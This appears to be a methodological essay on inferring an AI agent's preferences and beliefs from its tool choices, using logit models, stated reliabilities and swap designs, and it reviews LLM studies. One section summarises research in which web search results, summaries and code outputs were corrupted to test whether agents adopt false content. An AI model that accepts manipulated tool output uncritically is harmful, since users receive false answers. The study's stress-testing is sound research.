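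### Tools with different outcomes

These effects are large enough to distort an inference about values. The first agent picks A 86% of the time although it prefers B's outcome. Suppose B's listing gains praise that multiplies the odds of picking B by 10, which is Wang's estimate for mini. The agent would then pick A only 38% of the time. An analyst who knew both believed reliabilities exactly but ignored the praise would estimate the utility of Y at 1.58 instead of its true value of 1.2.

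A correction for the pull measured on one pair of equivalent tools could be badly wrong for a choice between tools with different outcomes. Subtracting the pull would work if it were a constant in the logit formula, but for nano it was far from constant. Praise multiplied the odds of choosing a tool by about 5 when the tool was in first place and by about 130 when it was in second, whereas a constant term would have given the same factor in both. The effect of order also varied. Nano favoured the first of two identical tools by 72 points, but it favoured the second place by 71 points when one tool had praise and too small a numeric limit.

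## How does varying the stated reliability separate belief from preference?

An agent's choices between tools A and B depend on believed reliability and utility only through their product, so observing more choices from the same list can't separate the two, but changing one while the other stays fixed can. An experimenter can't set the agent's beliefs directly, but can tell it each tool's success rate, vary the rates and see how its choices change. If the agent comes to believe that A is 10 percentage points more reliable, the value of calling A rises by 0.1 × (u_X − u_fail). The more the agent wants X, the more strongly it should respond, and it should not respond at all if it has no use for X.

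### Running the experiment

1. Choose outcomes X and Y, and one failure outcome that both tools share, such as an empty reply. In the running example, X is a paper's abstract and Y its full text.
2. Offer tool A, which delivers X, and tool B, which delivers Y. State a reliability for each, r_A and r_B, in the same words and in the same part of the listing.
3. Cross the levels. With 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 for each tool there are nine combinations, and the agent faces all of them.
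4. Swap the outcomes, so that A delivers Y and B delivers X, and repeat the nine combinations.
5. Draw the tools' names at random from invented words, and list each tool first half the time.
6. Fit the logit model to the picks.

The two rates have to vary independently. If they always rose and fell together, the experimenter would learn only the difference between the agent's responses to A's rate and to B's. If one always fell as the other rose, the experimenter would learn only the sum. The experimenter should also start a new conversation for each choice, because the results of earlier calls would give the agent its own evidence about the tools.

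If the agent believes the stated rates, the logit model becomes

log odds of A = a + b_A · r_A − b_B · r_B

with b_A = β · (u_X − u_fail) and b_B = β · (u_Y − u_fail). The intercept, a, is β times whatever favours A at every level of reliability, such as a lower cost or a tool-specific term.

### Reading the choices

The table gives the probability that the agent in the running example picks A. As before, β is 10, X is worth 1, Y is worth 1.2 and failure is worth 0. The costs are equal and neither tool has a tool-specific pull.

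| | B stated at 0.3 | B stated at 0.6 | B stated at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stated at 0.3 | 35% | 1% | under 1% |
| A stated at 0.6 | 92% | 23% | 1% |
| A stated at 0.9 | over 99% | 86% | 14% |

When the stated rates are equal, the agent picks A less than half the time, so it prefers Y. The log odds of picking A in those cells are β · r · (u_X − u_Y), where r is the shared stated rate, so they have the same sign at any rate above zero. The preference is easier to see at a high rate because a difference in utility matters more when the agent is likely to get the outcome. One cell with equal rates is enough to tell apart agents that looked identical when they relied on their own beliefs. The second agent in the earlier table, which trusted both tools at 0.75 and preferred X, also picked A 86% of the time under those conditions. If told that both tools work 60% of the time, it would pick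 A in 81% of cases, compared with 23% for the agent that prefers Y.

To learn how much more the agent values Y, the experimenter can hold B at 0.6 and raise A's rate until the agent picks each tool half the time. This break-even point is 0.72, where 0.72 × 1 equals 0.6 × 1.2. The ratio of the utilities is then

u_Y / u_X = 0.72 / 0.6 = 1.2

The slopes across the whole table give the same answer. With B at 0.6, raising A from 0.6 to 0.9 increases the log odds from −1.2 to 1.8, a slope of 10. With A at 0.9, raising B from 0.6 to 0.9 decreases them from 1.8 to −1.8, a slope of −12. Dividing 12 by 10 cancels β and gives 1.2.

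Both methods measure how much better an outcome is than failure. If a failure with either tool were worth −1, the slopes would be 20 and 22 in size, the break-even point would be 0.66, and the ratio would be 1.1. The agent would like X and Y as much as before, but a call would now be worth making partly to avoid the failure. A ratio from one experiment therefore doesn't apply to another in which failure has a different value.

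Once the slopes are known, the experimenter can use the agent's ordinary choices to work out what it believed about reliability before it was told anything. Suppose the agent can also make no call, which is worth 0, and that making a call carries no penalty. When the agent relies on its own beliefs, the log odds of calling A over making no call are β · p_A · u_X, or 9. Dividing by the slope of 10 gives its original belief, 0.9. Log odds of 9 mean the agent would decline to call A only about once in 8,000 requests, so the experimenter would need an alternative that the agent values more than making no call.

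### Why the outcomes change places

Suppose the agent also has a pull of 0.1 towards A, perhaps because of its name. With Y at 0.6, the break-even rate for X falls to 0.62 when A delivers X, which suggests a ratio of only 1.03. After the swap, A delivers Y and the break-even rate for X rises to 0.82, which suggests a ratio of 1.37. The two break-even rates average 0.72, which gives the correct ratio of 1.2.

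The swap also splits the intercept into a part that stays with the tool, such as a pull towards A, and a part that moves with the outcome and so changes sign. Suppose the longer reading time for full texts lowers the agent's utility by 0.05 compared with abstracts, and the intercept is 1.5 before the swap and 0.5 after it. Half the sum is 1, which is β times the pull, and half the difference is 0.5, which is β times the loss of utility from reading time. The swap can't distinguish a pull towards A from a lower cost of calling A, since both stay with the tool, so the experimenter has to make the costs of calling the tools equal.

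If the agent's trust attaches to the tools, the swap can reveal the order of X and Y without any stated reliabilities. On its own beliefs of 0.9 and 0.6, the agent picks A 86% of the time when A delivers X. When A delivers Y, it picks A 99% of the time. The log odds fall by 3 when X replaces Y as A's outcome, and in general the change is

β · (p_A + p_B) · (u_X − u_Y)

which has the sign of the preference, whatever the two beliefs are. But trust may attach to the outcome instead. An agent that expects abstracts to arrive 90% of the time and full texts 60% of the time, from any source, would pick the tool with the abstract 86% of the time in both arrangements, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that it prefers abstracts. The stated rates are there to correct that expectation.

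The swap cancels a bias only if the bias is constant, and the effect of praise varied in Wang's trials. Neutral listings with invented names leave less room for such effects.

### The same problem in hiring

Economists who study discrimination also have to separate beliefs from preferences. An employer may offer one group lower wages out of dislike, which economists call taste-based discrimination, or because they believe the group is less productive. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) show that many combinations of preferences and beliefs produce the same hiring decisions. Of the 105 papers on discrimination they reviewed from leading economics journals, 62% discussed whether preferences or beliefs were the source, but fewer than 7% tested whether the beliefs were wrong.

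A common test compares hiring decisions with how productive the groups actually are. For tools, the equivalent would compare an agent's picks with the tools' true success rates. Either comparison works only if the employers or agents know the truth. In an experiment by Bohren and colleagues, participants acting as employers saw 20 worker profiles and named the highest wage they would pay each worker to answer questions. They offered Americans less than Indians, although the Americans had done slightly better (the difference was not statistically significant). A comparison with true performance would have suggested that the employers disliked Americans. But when the researchers asked the employers what they expected, they found that the employers thought Americans had done much worse.

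The researchers then told the employers each group's average score and asked for wage offers to ten more workers. The offers moved in the direction that correct beliefs would predict. Bohren and colleagues argue that employers whose mistaken beliefs mask a dislike are unlikely to change their offers when given credible information. The tool experiment is similar, with stated reliabilities in place of average scores, but a language model might fail to respond because it overlooked the number or didn't believe it. An analyst who took this for a preference would again be confusing the effect of a belief with a preference.

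### What has to be true

The analysis so far assumes full uptake, meaning that the believed reliability equals the stated one. If uptake is only one half, the agent ends up midway between its own belief and the stated rate. Told that both tools work 60% of the time, the agent that started at 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B would now trust them at 0.75 and 0.6. It would pick A 57% of the time, which in a single arrangement looks like a preference for X. The ratio of the slopes would still be right as long as uptake, even if incomplete, is equal for both tools. Here both slopes would halve, to 5 and 6, and their ratio would still be 1.2. But if the agent fully accepted what it heard about A and gave only half weight to what it heard about B, the slopes would be 10 and 6, and X would seem to be worth more than Y.

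A long record of results may convince the agent more than a stated percentage. Bohren and colleagues propose a similar approach for hiring, in which employers receive more and more signals of the same kind, such as customer reviews, until these outweigh their initial beliefs. Suppose the agent's initial trust in A is equivalent to having seen nine successes in ten runs. A log with 60 successes in 100 runs would lower its estimate of A's reliability to 0.63, and one with 600 successes in 1,000 runs would lower it to about 0.60. Any remaining lean would be hard to attribute to the initial trust.

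The stated rate must also affect choices only through the belief that the tool will work. An agent might be drawn to high numbers themselves, or guess that a tool that often fails also returns poorer results when it succeeds. If the number itself added 5 to both slopes, they would rise from 10 and 12 to 15 and 17, and their ratio would fall from 1.2 to 1.13. The order of the tools at equal rates would not change, since both would carry the same number. A control condition could measure this effect by having both tools return the same thing whether they succeed or fail. The slopes should then be zero, and any remaining slope must come from the number.

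Failure must have the same utility with both tools. If a failed call to A corrupts a file, at a utility of −1, while a failed call to B returns nothing, the slope for A is 20 and the slope for B is 12. An analyst who assumed that the failures were equivalent would conclude that X is worth 1.67 times as much as Y. After the swap, A would deliver Y and have a slope of 22, whereas B had a slope of 12 when it delivered Y. The analyst could infer from this discrepancy that the failures differ. The analyst could still recover the difference between X and Y, because changing A's outcome from X to Y raises A's slope by 2, and changing B's from Y to X lowers B's slope by 2.

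Finally, the choice rule has to be stable, with the same β and the same utilities in every cell. Buchanan and Foster tested part of this by adding a third asset with a lower return and a higher risk than the first two. Under the logit model, this should not change the relative odds of choosing the original two. Their index equals 1 when the odds don't change, and its average ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.12 for Gemma 4. A single comparison would score 0.92 if the odds changed by about 17%, and 0.12 if they changed about 15-fold. An experimenter should therefore keep the list of tools the same length in every trial, and be careful about adding a "no call" option to only some trials.

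The same models did much better on the direction of their choices. When one asset had a higher return and lower risk, all twelve models always gave it the higher probability, after the researchers corrected for menu position. This result is some reason to trust an order inferred from equal rates more than a ratio, though choices between assets may not predict choices between tools well.

### Distorted probabilities

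Even an agent that believes a stated rate may not weigh it in proportion. People often treat the step from 90% to 100% as bigger than the step from 50% to 60%, and economists describe this with a weighting function, w, that replaces the probability p in the formula with a decision weight w(p). In *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026), the only requirements are that w rises with p, that w(0) is 0 and that w(1) is 1. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) combines a logit choice rule with a specific form that Gonzalez and Wu used in 1999. With one of its two parameters set to 1, it is

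w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

At γ = 1 there is no distortion. At γ = 0.6, the agent gives a rate of 0.3 a weight of 0.38, a rate of 0.6 a weight of 0.56, and a rate of 0.9 a weight of 0.79.

With equal stated rates, both outcomes get the same weight. The agent compares w(r) · u_X with w(r) · u_Y, and since w(r) is positive, the comparison still reveals which outcome it prefers. But the break-even point no longer gives the right ratio. With B at 0.6, the agent with γ = 0.6 is indifferent when w(r_A) = 1.2 × 0.56 = 0.67, which happens at r_A = 0.77. Dividing by 0.6 gives 1.28 instead of 1.2. The error also depends on where the experimenter looks:

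| B's stated reliability | Break-even for A | Apparent u_Y / u_X |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 1.39 |
| 0.6 | 0.77 | 1.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.10 |

An apparent ratio that drifts like this is a sign of distortion, since an undistorted agent would give 1.2 in every row. The crossed design can still recover the ratio. Raising A from 0.3 to 0.9 changes the log odds by β · u_X · (w(0.9) − w(0.3)), or 4.13, and raising B over the same range changes them by 4.96. Dividing the second change by the first cancels the unknown weights and gives 1.2. This method requires the same distortion for both tools. It also depends heavily on the logit formula, because it compares sizes of changes in log odds, whereas inferring the order of preference from choices at equal stated rates requires only that the agent picks the better option more often.

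Studies of language models already use weighting functions of this kind. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fits one to the risky choices of reasoning and conversational models. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) also applies one, and reports that models' decisions are unstable under epistemic uncertainty. A weighting curve estimated in one setting may therefore correct poorly in another, so comparisons in which the weights cancel are safer.

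### One tool with two outcomes

An experimenter who only wants to know which outcome the agent prefers can go back to the single tool that fetches either the abstract or the full text. If the agent believes that both requests have reliability p, the log odds of asking for X are β · p · (u_X − u_Y). For any p above zero, the sign depends only on which outcome the agent prefers, even if the agent disbelieves what the experimenter says about the tool.

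The weak point was that the agent might expect full texts to fail more often than abstracts. The experimenter can make that expectation less likely by having any failure happen before the choice matters. For example, the listing could say that the archive holds both versions of every paper and that the only known fault is a connection that sometimes drops before the archive reads the request. The agent still has to believe this, but that is easier than believing a particular number. However, the experimenter can no longer recover the ratio. The size of the log odds depends on β, p and the difference in utility, so log odds near zero may mean that the outcomes are nearly equal in value or that the agent expects the call to fail.

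### An announced random draw

A random device can be used to recover the ratio while the agent's belief about the tool still cancels out. The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed a version of this in the 1920s. He wanted to measure a person's utilities before knowing any of their beliefs, so he looked for a proposition that the person did not care about for its own sake and thought equally likely to be true or false. A coin landing heads is a natural candidate. If someone who prefers Y to X is indifferent between "Y if heads, X if tails" and "X if heads, Y if tails", they must think heads and tails equally likely. The test swaps the prizes, much as the tool experiment swaps the outcomes.

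With such a proposition, belief cancels out of the comparison. In *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, MacBride and Marion (2023) give the algebra for a choice between "ω1 if p, ω4 otherwise" and "ω2 if p, ω3 otherwise", where p is the proposition and each ω is something the person might get. The person believes p and its negation equally, so the belief is a common factor. Indifference then means that u(ω1) + u(ω4) = u(ω2) + u(ω3), or that the gap in utility between ω1 and ω2 equals the gap between ω3 and ω4. If the agent in the running example had to choose between X for certain and a coin toss between Y and failure, it would compare 1 with 0.6 and take X. This choice shows that going from failure to X matters more to the agent than going from X to Y, so Y is worth less than twice as much as X.

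Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann extended the idea in 1963 by allowing devices with any known probability. HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* explains that their acts assign a lottery with objective probabilities to each state, whereas Savage's assign an outcome. The usual example is a bet on a horse race, where the true probabilities are unknown, that pays out in spins of a roulette wheel with known probabilities.

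For tools, whether the call succeeds is the horse race. Suppose that the agent must make one call and can choose between two instructions. Under the first, a successful call delivers X. Under the second, a successful call triggers an announced random draw, which delivers Y with probability q and the failure outcome otherwise. With failure worth 0, the agent compares p · u_X with p · q · u_Y. Its belief p cancels, and it is indifferent when

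q = u_X / u_Y = 1 / 1.2 ≈ 0.83

Both instructions lead to the same result if the call fails, so it doesn't matter whether the agent's utilities would be different in that case. The same method can measure the agent's trust in a tool. If the agent is indifferent between getting X whenever A works and getting X from a draw with probability 0.9, it believes A works with probability 0.9.

This design requires the agent to believe the announced q for the draw instead of a stated reliability for the tool. That is probably an improvement, because a random number generator has no brand, history or provider with something to sell. But a language model can't watch the draw, so it has to take the experimenter's word for it. Distorted probability weighting can also still affect the break-even q. In economics, *A Subjective Spin on Roulette Wheels* (2003) avoids the need for a randomizing device with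 known probabilities by defining a mixture of two acts from the agent's preferences alone. It shows that such mixtures obey the same algebra as those made with a roulette wheel, though the experimenter then has to infer more from the agent's choices.

### Fitting the model to a language model's choices

An experimenter can get the log odds from a language model in two ways. If the model has open weights, the experimenter can read the scores it gives to the possible next tokens. Buchanan and Foster did this for seven models choosing between assets labelled A and B. At temperature 1, the gap between the scores for A and B is the log odds. They ran a linear regression of that gap on the differences in the assets' attributes, then divided one slope by another to get a measure of risk aversion that does not depend on the scale of the scores. One pass through the model gives the gap exactly, so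 the experimenter does not need to sample the same choice hundreds of times.

To remove the effect of position, they showed every pair again with the assets swapped and averaged the two log odds for each asset. Suppose that being shown first adds 2 to a tool's log odds. In the cell with A at 0.9 and B at 0.6, the log odds of A would be 3.8 when A comes first and −0.2 when B does. The average is 1.8, the value without any position effect.

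For a tool call, the relevant score gap is where the model begins to write the tool's name, and the two names should start with different tokens. If the model reasons before it calls a tool, the choice is usually settled by the time it writes the name, and the scores will be close to certainty for one tool. The experimenter would then have to rerun the reasoning from the start many times and count how often the model chooses each tool.

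Counting is also the only option for closed models that don't disclose their scores. If the agent picks A in Y_j of n_j trials in cell j, the experimenter looks for the intercept and slopes that maximise

Σ_j [Y_j · ln P_j + (n_j − Y_j) · ln(1 − P_j)]

where P_j is the probability of A that the logit formula predicts. This is the standard method for human choices too, and Buchanan and Foster used it for the closed models in their study. The fit was uneven. A measure that runs from 0, for no better than chance, towards 1 was 0.89 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite but only 0.43 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the formula missed a lot of what drove that model's choices.

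Counts are most informative near the break-even point. After 100 picks in the cell where the agent chooses A 86% of the time, the standard error of the log odds is about 0.3. In the cell where it chooses A more than 99% of the time, the standard error is about 1.5, and all 100 picks would often be A. A sensible experimenter would run a few trials at widely spaced rates to find roughly where the agent switches, then concentrate on rates around that point.

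Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to hotel rooms in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* They gave models 240 pairs of rooms that differed in price and six features, and asked them to choose one room from each pair for a user. Dividing a feature's coefficient by the price coefficient gives the extra price at which the model would be indifferent between having the feature and not having it, just as a break-even rate marks the point of indifference between tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro would pay HK$849 more for access to the hotel's club, about twice the HK$437 that an earlier study found for human guests.

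Some of their difficulties would also arise with tools. Llama 3.3 70B would pay HK$1,874 for club access when the prompt described the breakfast and evening cocktails, but only HK$864 when it just mentioned the club. The descriptions of X and Y should therefore be about equally long and detailed, or the ratio will partly reflect differences in how they are described. Several smaller models chose the first room regardless of its features, or appeared to prefer higher prices, and the researchers excluded them because their estimates made no sense.

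When the user was a student on a tight budget, Gemini chose the cheaper room every time, so the researchers could not fit a logit model to its choices. They had set the temperature to 0, which makes Gemini's answers to a repeated question nearly identical, so any noise had to come from differences between the pairs. The same problem would arise with an agent that always picked the more valuable tool, because the best-fitting β would be infinite. The experimenter could still bound the ratio of Y's value to X's. If B's stated rate is 0.6 and the agent always picks B when A is at 0.70 and always picks A when A is at 0.75, Y is worth between 1.17 and 1.25 times as much as X.

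No one appears to have run the full experiment on real tool calls. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) comes closest. The study gave 11 models a recurring task, such as sending invoices, and two tools with invented names and equal costs. A log showed how often each tool had succeeded in its last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool's success rate was between 80% and 93%, the worse tool's was between 50% and 70%, and each was listed first equally often. The models named the tool they would call first, but no tool ran. Because both tools did the same job, the choices don't show how the models value different outcomes.

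The models nearly always followed the log. Even when told that the better tool had just failed, they named the worse one only 0.4% of the time if the only other note in memory was irrelevant. This rose to 11.6% when the note was a lesson that the same model had written about that failure. Most of the increase came from tasks where the log did not say that failures were independent of one another. Nakayashiki points out that an agent can then reasonably read a recent failure as a sign of a current fault. An experimenter who states a reliability should therefore also say that each call succeeds or fails independently, since otherwise the agent could reasonably estimate a different rate for the next call. And because the models chose the better tool so consistently, the rates would have to be much closer together before anyone could estimate a slope.

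## Do models believe the reliability they are told?

Nakayashiki's models nearly always chose the tool with the better log, so models can act on evidence about reliability that an experimenter gives them. But this was an easy case, because the logs covered hundreds of runs and the tools had invented names. A single stated percentage is weaker evidence, and an agent may already have its own view of a familiar tool.

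### How partial uptake distorts the estimate

Let m be the agent's prior, meaning the reliability it believed in before anyone stated a figure. With uptake λ and a stated reliability r, the believed reliability is

p = (1 − λ) · m + λ · r

For example, an agent might treat the stated figure as if it summarised ten runs of the tool. If its prior also carries the weight of ten runs, uptake is 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5.

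In the running example, suppose the agent's prior for A is 0.9, while its prior for B and the stated rate for B are both 0.6. The agent then believes B's reliability is 0.6 whatever the uptake, so calling B is worth 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72. The agent is indifferent between the tools when it believes that A works 72% of the time. With an uptake of 0.5, it believes this when the stated rate for A is 0.54, because 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.54 = 0.72. An analyst who assumes full uptake divides 0.54 by 0.6 and concludes that Y is worth 0.9 times as much as X. The true ratio is 1.2, so the analyst wrongly infers that the agent values X more than Y.

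| Uptake | Stated rate for A at break-even | Apparent u_Y / u_X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 1.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.675 | 1.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Below an uptake of 0.2 there is no break-even point, because the agent prefers A even when told that it never works.

The error can also go the other way. If the agent's prior for A were 0.6 and its uptake 0.5, the break-even rate would be 0.84 and Y would seem to be worth 1.4 times as much as X. With partial uptake, the break-even method gives the right ratio only if the agent's prior beliefs alone would make it indifferent between the tools. In this example, that requires a prior of 0.72 for A.

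Swapping the outcomes between the tools reveals the problem, provided that the agent's priors are tied to the tools. When A delivers Y and B delivers X at a stated rate of 0.6, the agent with a prior of 0.9 for A is indifferent between the tools when A's stated rate is 0.10. That suggests the agent values Y six times as much as X, but its choices before the swap suggested 0.9 times as much. No pair of utilities fits both results if the agent accepts the stated rates and has no other reason to favour a tool.

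The ratio of the slopes is safer, because the prior goes into the intercept, but it is still accurate only if uptake is equal for both tools. If uptake is 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B, the slopes are 5 and 4.8, and the apparent ratio is 0.96, which again reverses the order. After the swap, the slopes are 6 for A and 4 for B, and the ratio is 1.5. The square root of the product of the two ratios is the correct value, 1.2, but this works only if uptake depends on the tool. If the agent were instead more sceptical of any figure about full texts, the ratio would be 0.96 both before and after the swap.

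A model could easily believe the stated reliability of some real tools more than others. Claude may hold a firm view of how well Anthropic's own file editor works, because it trained on that tool, whereas it has no such history with an invented one. If told that the editor works 30% of the time, Claude would have to weigh that figure against its existing view.

### What models do with a stated accuracy

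Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) come closest to directly measuring how much models believe the reliability they are told. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, they gave small models four-choice questions, each with a suggested answer. In one experiment, they told the models how often the source of the suggestion was right, at nine levels from 0% to 100%, and that its errors were spread evenly across the three wrong options.

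An agent that believed this and applied Bayes' rule would change the log odds of the suggested answer by

ln(3r / (1 − r))

A source that is right 25% of the time does no better than chance, so its suggestion should change nothing. Below 25%, the suggestion should make the answer less likely. Between stated accuracies of 5% and 95%, the shift should rise by 5.89. It rose by 1.46 for Qwen 3.5-2B and by 0.40 for Gemma 4-E2B, or about 25% and 7% of what full acceptance requires. (These percentages refer to log odds, so they are only roughly comparable with λ.)

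Both models also moved towards the suggested answer when the stated accuracy was 25%, and even when it was zero. They could move away from an answer if the hint said outright that it was wrong, but they didn't infer this from the stated accuracy. The models seem to favour any suggested answer and respond only weakly to the stated accuracy. An analyst who saw only their choices at one stated accuracy would mistake this general tendency to follow suggestions for trust in the hint.

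These models have only a few billion parameters, and larger ones can do far better. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models in 324 scenarios, each with three decisions about whether to rely on a partner, check its work or help it. The prompt stated how the partner's performance was determined and what every action cost, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at each step. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 96.9% of scenarios. The other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5% of scenarios.

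So uptake is not always weak in language models. But this setting favoured uptake, because the model had no prior experience of the partner and could rely only on the stated rules. A tool experiment with invented names is similar in that respect.

A poor choice in these scenarios also doesn't prove that the model rejected what it was told. Chu and Huang built 36 pairs of histories to test whether models change their decision when the evidence calls for it and keep it otherwise. Claude Sonnet 5 got this right in all 36 pairs, but chose the best action in both halves of only 31. In one scenario, the cheapest policy was to keep a partner on a basic contract after a success and switch to a performance contract after a failure. Sonnet and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the performance contract after a success and a guaranteed contract after a failure. They responded to the evidence but bought more protection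 than the stated costs justified. We can't tell from these choices whether they trusted the partner too little or gave failure more weight than the stated costs implied.

In 24 of the scenarios, the researchers also gave the models the exact probabilities that followed from the rules and the evidence. This corrected some errors but introduced others, so a model given the right probability can still act on it badly.

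### Accepting what a tool returns

An agent using a real tool sees the tool's output, not just a reliability figure, and has to decide whether to use that output. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested how readily 14 models accept a wrong result. They rewrote web search results to support a false answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. They also put a false claim into another model's summary of a document and altered the numbers a code executor returned.

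The adoption rate is how often the wrong content ended up in the agent's final answer, among cases where the agent received it. The override rate is the same measure for items that the model usually got right without the tool. Averaged over the models, with plausible errors, the rates were:

| Tool | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by another model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
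| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, still adopted the false search answer in roughly half of cases on a subset of 90 questions. When they had answered correctly on their own, they switched to the false answer 33% to 40% of the time. In the main experiment, larger models usually resisted better, but not with every tool. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for agents that could consult a graph neural network, a model trained to make predictions about linked data. The agents adopted its output wholesale, and more capable agents did so more completely.

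High adoption suggests that agents start with a strong prior in favour of their tools, but it is an imperfect measure of belief. When two Qwen models gave the user a wrong number from the code executor, their reasoning had mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases, and the correct value in 73% and 64%. The prompt had told them to use the executor, so they may have been following an instruction they had reason to doubt. If so, an analyst who inferred their trust in the executor from their final answers would overestimate it.

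How a model receives a number also matters. Six of the models adopted the executor's wrong number 40.2% of the time when their own tool call returned it, but only 1.8% of the time when the user supplied the same number in the prompt. Yang and colleagues caution that the models had a tool only in the first condition. Having an executor gives a model a reason to leave the arithmetic to it.

### Reliability labels

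Yang and colleagues then attached a reliability label to each corrupted search result and told six models to consider it when choosing an answer. In a second version, they attached the labels without the instruction. The table gives the mean adoption rates. The runs without labels are the same in both columns.

| Label | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| 0.10 | 71.5% | 75.3% |
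| 0.50 | 71.8% | 74.7% |
| 0.95 | 73.7% | 75.8% |
| Low | 70.3% | 73.8% |
| High | 74.9% | 74.6% |

Even with the instruction, raising the stated reliability from 0.10 to 0.95 hardly changed what the models did. On the questions that allow a direct comparison, adoption rose by 2.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Changing the stated reliability from "Low" to "High" raised adoption by 4.4 points, which was significant after the correction. One possible reason is that it is unclear what a bare 0.10 in a data field is a proportion of, whereas "Low" is hard to misread.

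Some of the fall from 75.4% was unrelated to the stated reliability. GPT-5.4-mini adopted 72.0% of the false answers without a label, 66.9% at 0.10 and 66.8% at 0.95. The instruction to consider reliability may have made it more careful in general. The questions on which it received the false answer also varied between conditions, which can shift these rates. An experimenter who compared a low stated rate only with no stated rate could mistake either effect for uptake of the stated rate.

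Dividing 2.3 points by 85 does not give a valid estimate of uptake for tools (0.03), because the experiment measures whether a model accepts a result after the tool has been chosen. The result itself is also evidence. If several well-written search results agree on a name, a model may reasonably think the name is more likely to be right than the label suggests.

Every result also carried the same label, so the model had no more reliable result to use instead. Suppose a search with a stated reliability of 0.10 returns the name of a match's winner, and the model has no other information about who won. A one-in-ten chance of being right may still be better than any guess the model could make, so it could fully believe the label and still report the name. Tool choice would be different, because the model could switch to a second tool with a stated reliability of 0.95.

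The reliability a source needs to be worth following therefore depends on how well the model would do alone. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated this threshold for nine models, using a source whose wrong answers were close to the correct ones. Even when the source was always wrong in this way, it improved the answers of eight of the models on questions they were very unlikely to get right alone. The threshold rose with the model's own competence, so the same source could help on one question and do harm on another. The best test of whether a model believes a reliability label would use questions it answers correctly on its own. If it believes a label of 0.10 on those questions, it should nearly always reject a conflicting result.

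### Algorithms and human experts

An experiment on delegation comes closer to a choice between tools. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) first asked eight models from 2023 and 2024 to rate, from 1 to 100, how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks. All eight rated the human higher on average, by between 5.1 points (Claude 3 Sonnet) and 30.7 points (a Llama 3 model).

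The researchers then showed the models ten predictions by the expert, ten by the algorithm and the actual outcomes, for tasks such as diagnosing heart disease. One of the two had been right nine times and the other five. Each model had to bet $100 on which would get the next case right.

The better predictor was the human in half the trials and the algorithm in the other half, so a model that followed the record would have split its bets evenly. The models bet on the algorithm about 70% of the time when the task was to predict student performance or reoffending. Of the six tasks, their bets were closest to even on heart disease, where they chose the algorithm 53% of the time, chose the human 35% of the time, and made no clear choice in the rest. According to the study's regression, a smaller model on a typical task would bet on the better predictor about 78% of the time if it was the algorithm,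 but only 31% if it was the human. For a larger model, the figures are 97% and 68%.

Both predictors did the same job for the same prize, so the lean towards the algorithm can't reflect a difference in the value of the outcome. A firm prior might explain it. Suppose a model starts out believing that algorithms are 20 percentage points more accurate than people, and holds that belief as firmly as if it had seen more than 20 earlier cases from each. It could then reasonably bet on an algorithm with five hits against a human with nine. But the same models had rated the human as more trustworthy. If those ratings reflected their beliefs about accuracy, their prior should have favoured the human.

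The ratings may have measured something other than beliefs about accuracy. A person can trust a doctor more than a program because the doctor is accountable, and text written by people who feel that way could have shaped the models' answers. Or the word "algorithm" may have influenced the models' bets, whatever they believed about accuracy. Difficulty with counting hits can't fully explain the results, because the models showed no consistent preference for either algorithm when Bo and colleagues replaced the human with a second one on two of the tasks.

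The pattern has changed in newer models. In January 2026, Bo and colleagues repeated both experiments with six models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 families. In their new regression, a smaller model bets on the better predictor about 93% of the time when it is the human and 98% when it is the algorithm, and the difference is no longer clearly significant. The average gap in ratings is now close to zero for most of the models, but all six now rate the algorithm above the human more often than the reverse. Uptake measured on one generation of models is therefore a poor guide to the next, and an experimenter should measure it on the model under study.

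### Why a response might be weak

If an agent's choices barely change when a tool's stated success rate changes, the agent may not believe the stated rate. This can be sensible, because in real use the rate in a tool's listing often comes from the provider, who wants the agent to call the tool. The agent should trust the same rate more when it appears in a log kept by the user's own system. If the agent's choices respond more strongly to changes in the rate when it appears there, the agent was probably discounting the provider's claim.

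Inattention would produce the same flat response. It seems to explain part of the result with the labels, because numerical labels had almost no effect until Yang and colleagues told the models to consider them. But the effect was still small afterwards, so either the models kept overlooking the labels or something else limited the effect. A model has much less to overlook in a tool experiment with two short listings than on a page of search results.

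An agent with a firm prior about a tool's reliability still updates on new evidence, but slowly. It thinks the stated figure is honest, but has seen so much other evidence that one more number changes its beliefs little. To distinguish this from disbelief, we can add more evidence of the same kind and see whether the agent's choices keep shifting.

The agent may also accept the stated rate but favour one tool for other reasons. A constant preference of this kind doesn't change the slopes, so a flat slope is evidence against it as the whole explanation. But if the preference is very large, the agent will choose the same tool at every stated rate, and no slope will appear. Making the favoured tool's outcome much less valuable should eventually stop the agent from always choosing it and show whether the stated rate matters.

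These explanations are compatible. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the models seem to have favoured the suggested answer and responded only weakly to the stated accuracy.

### Checking that the figure was accepted

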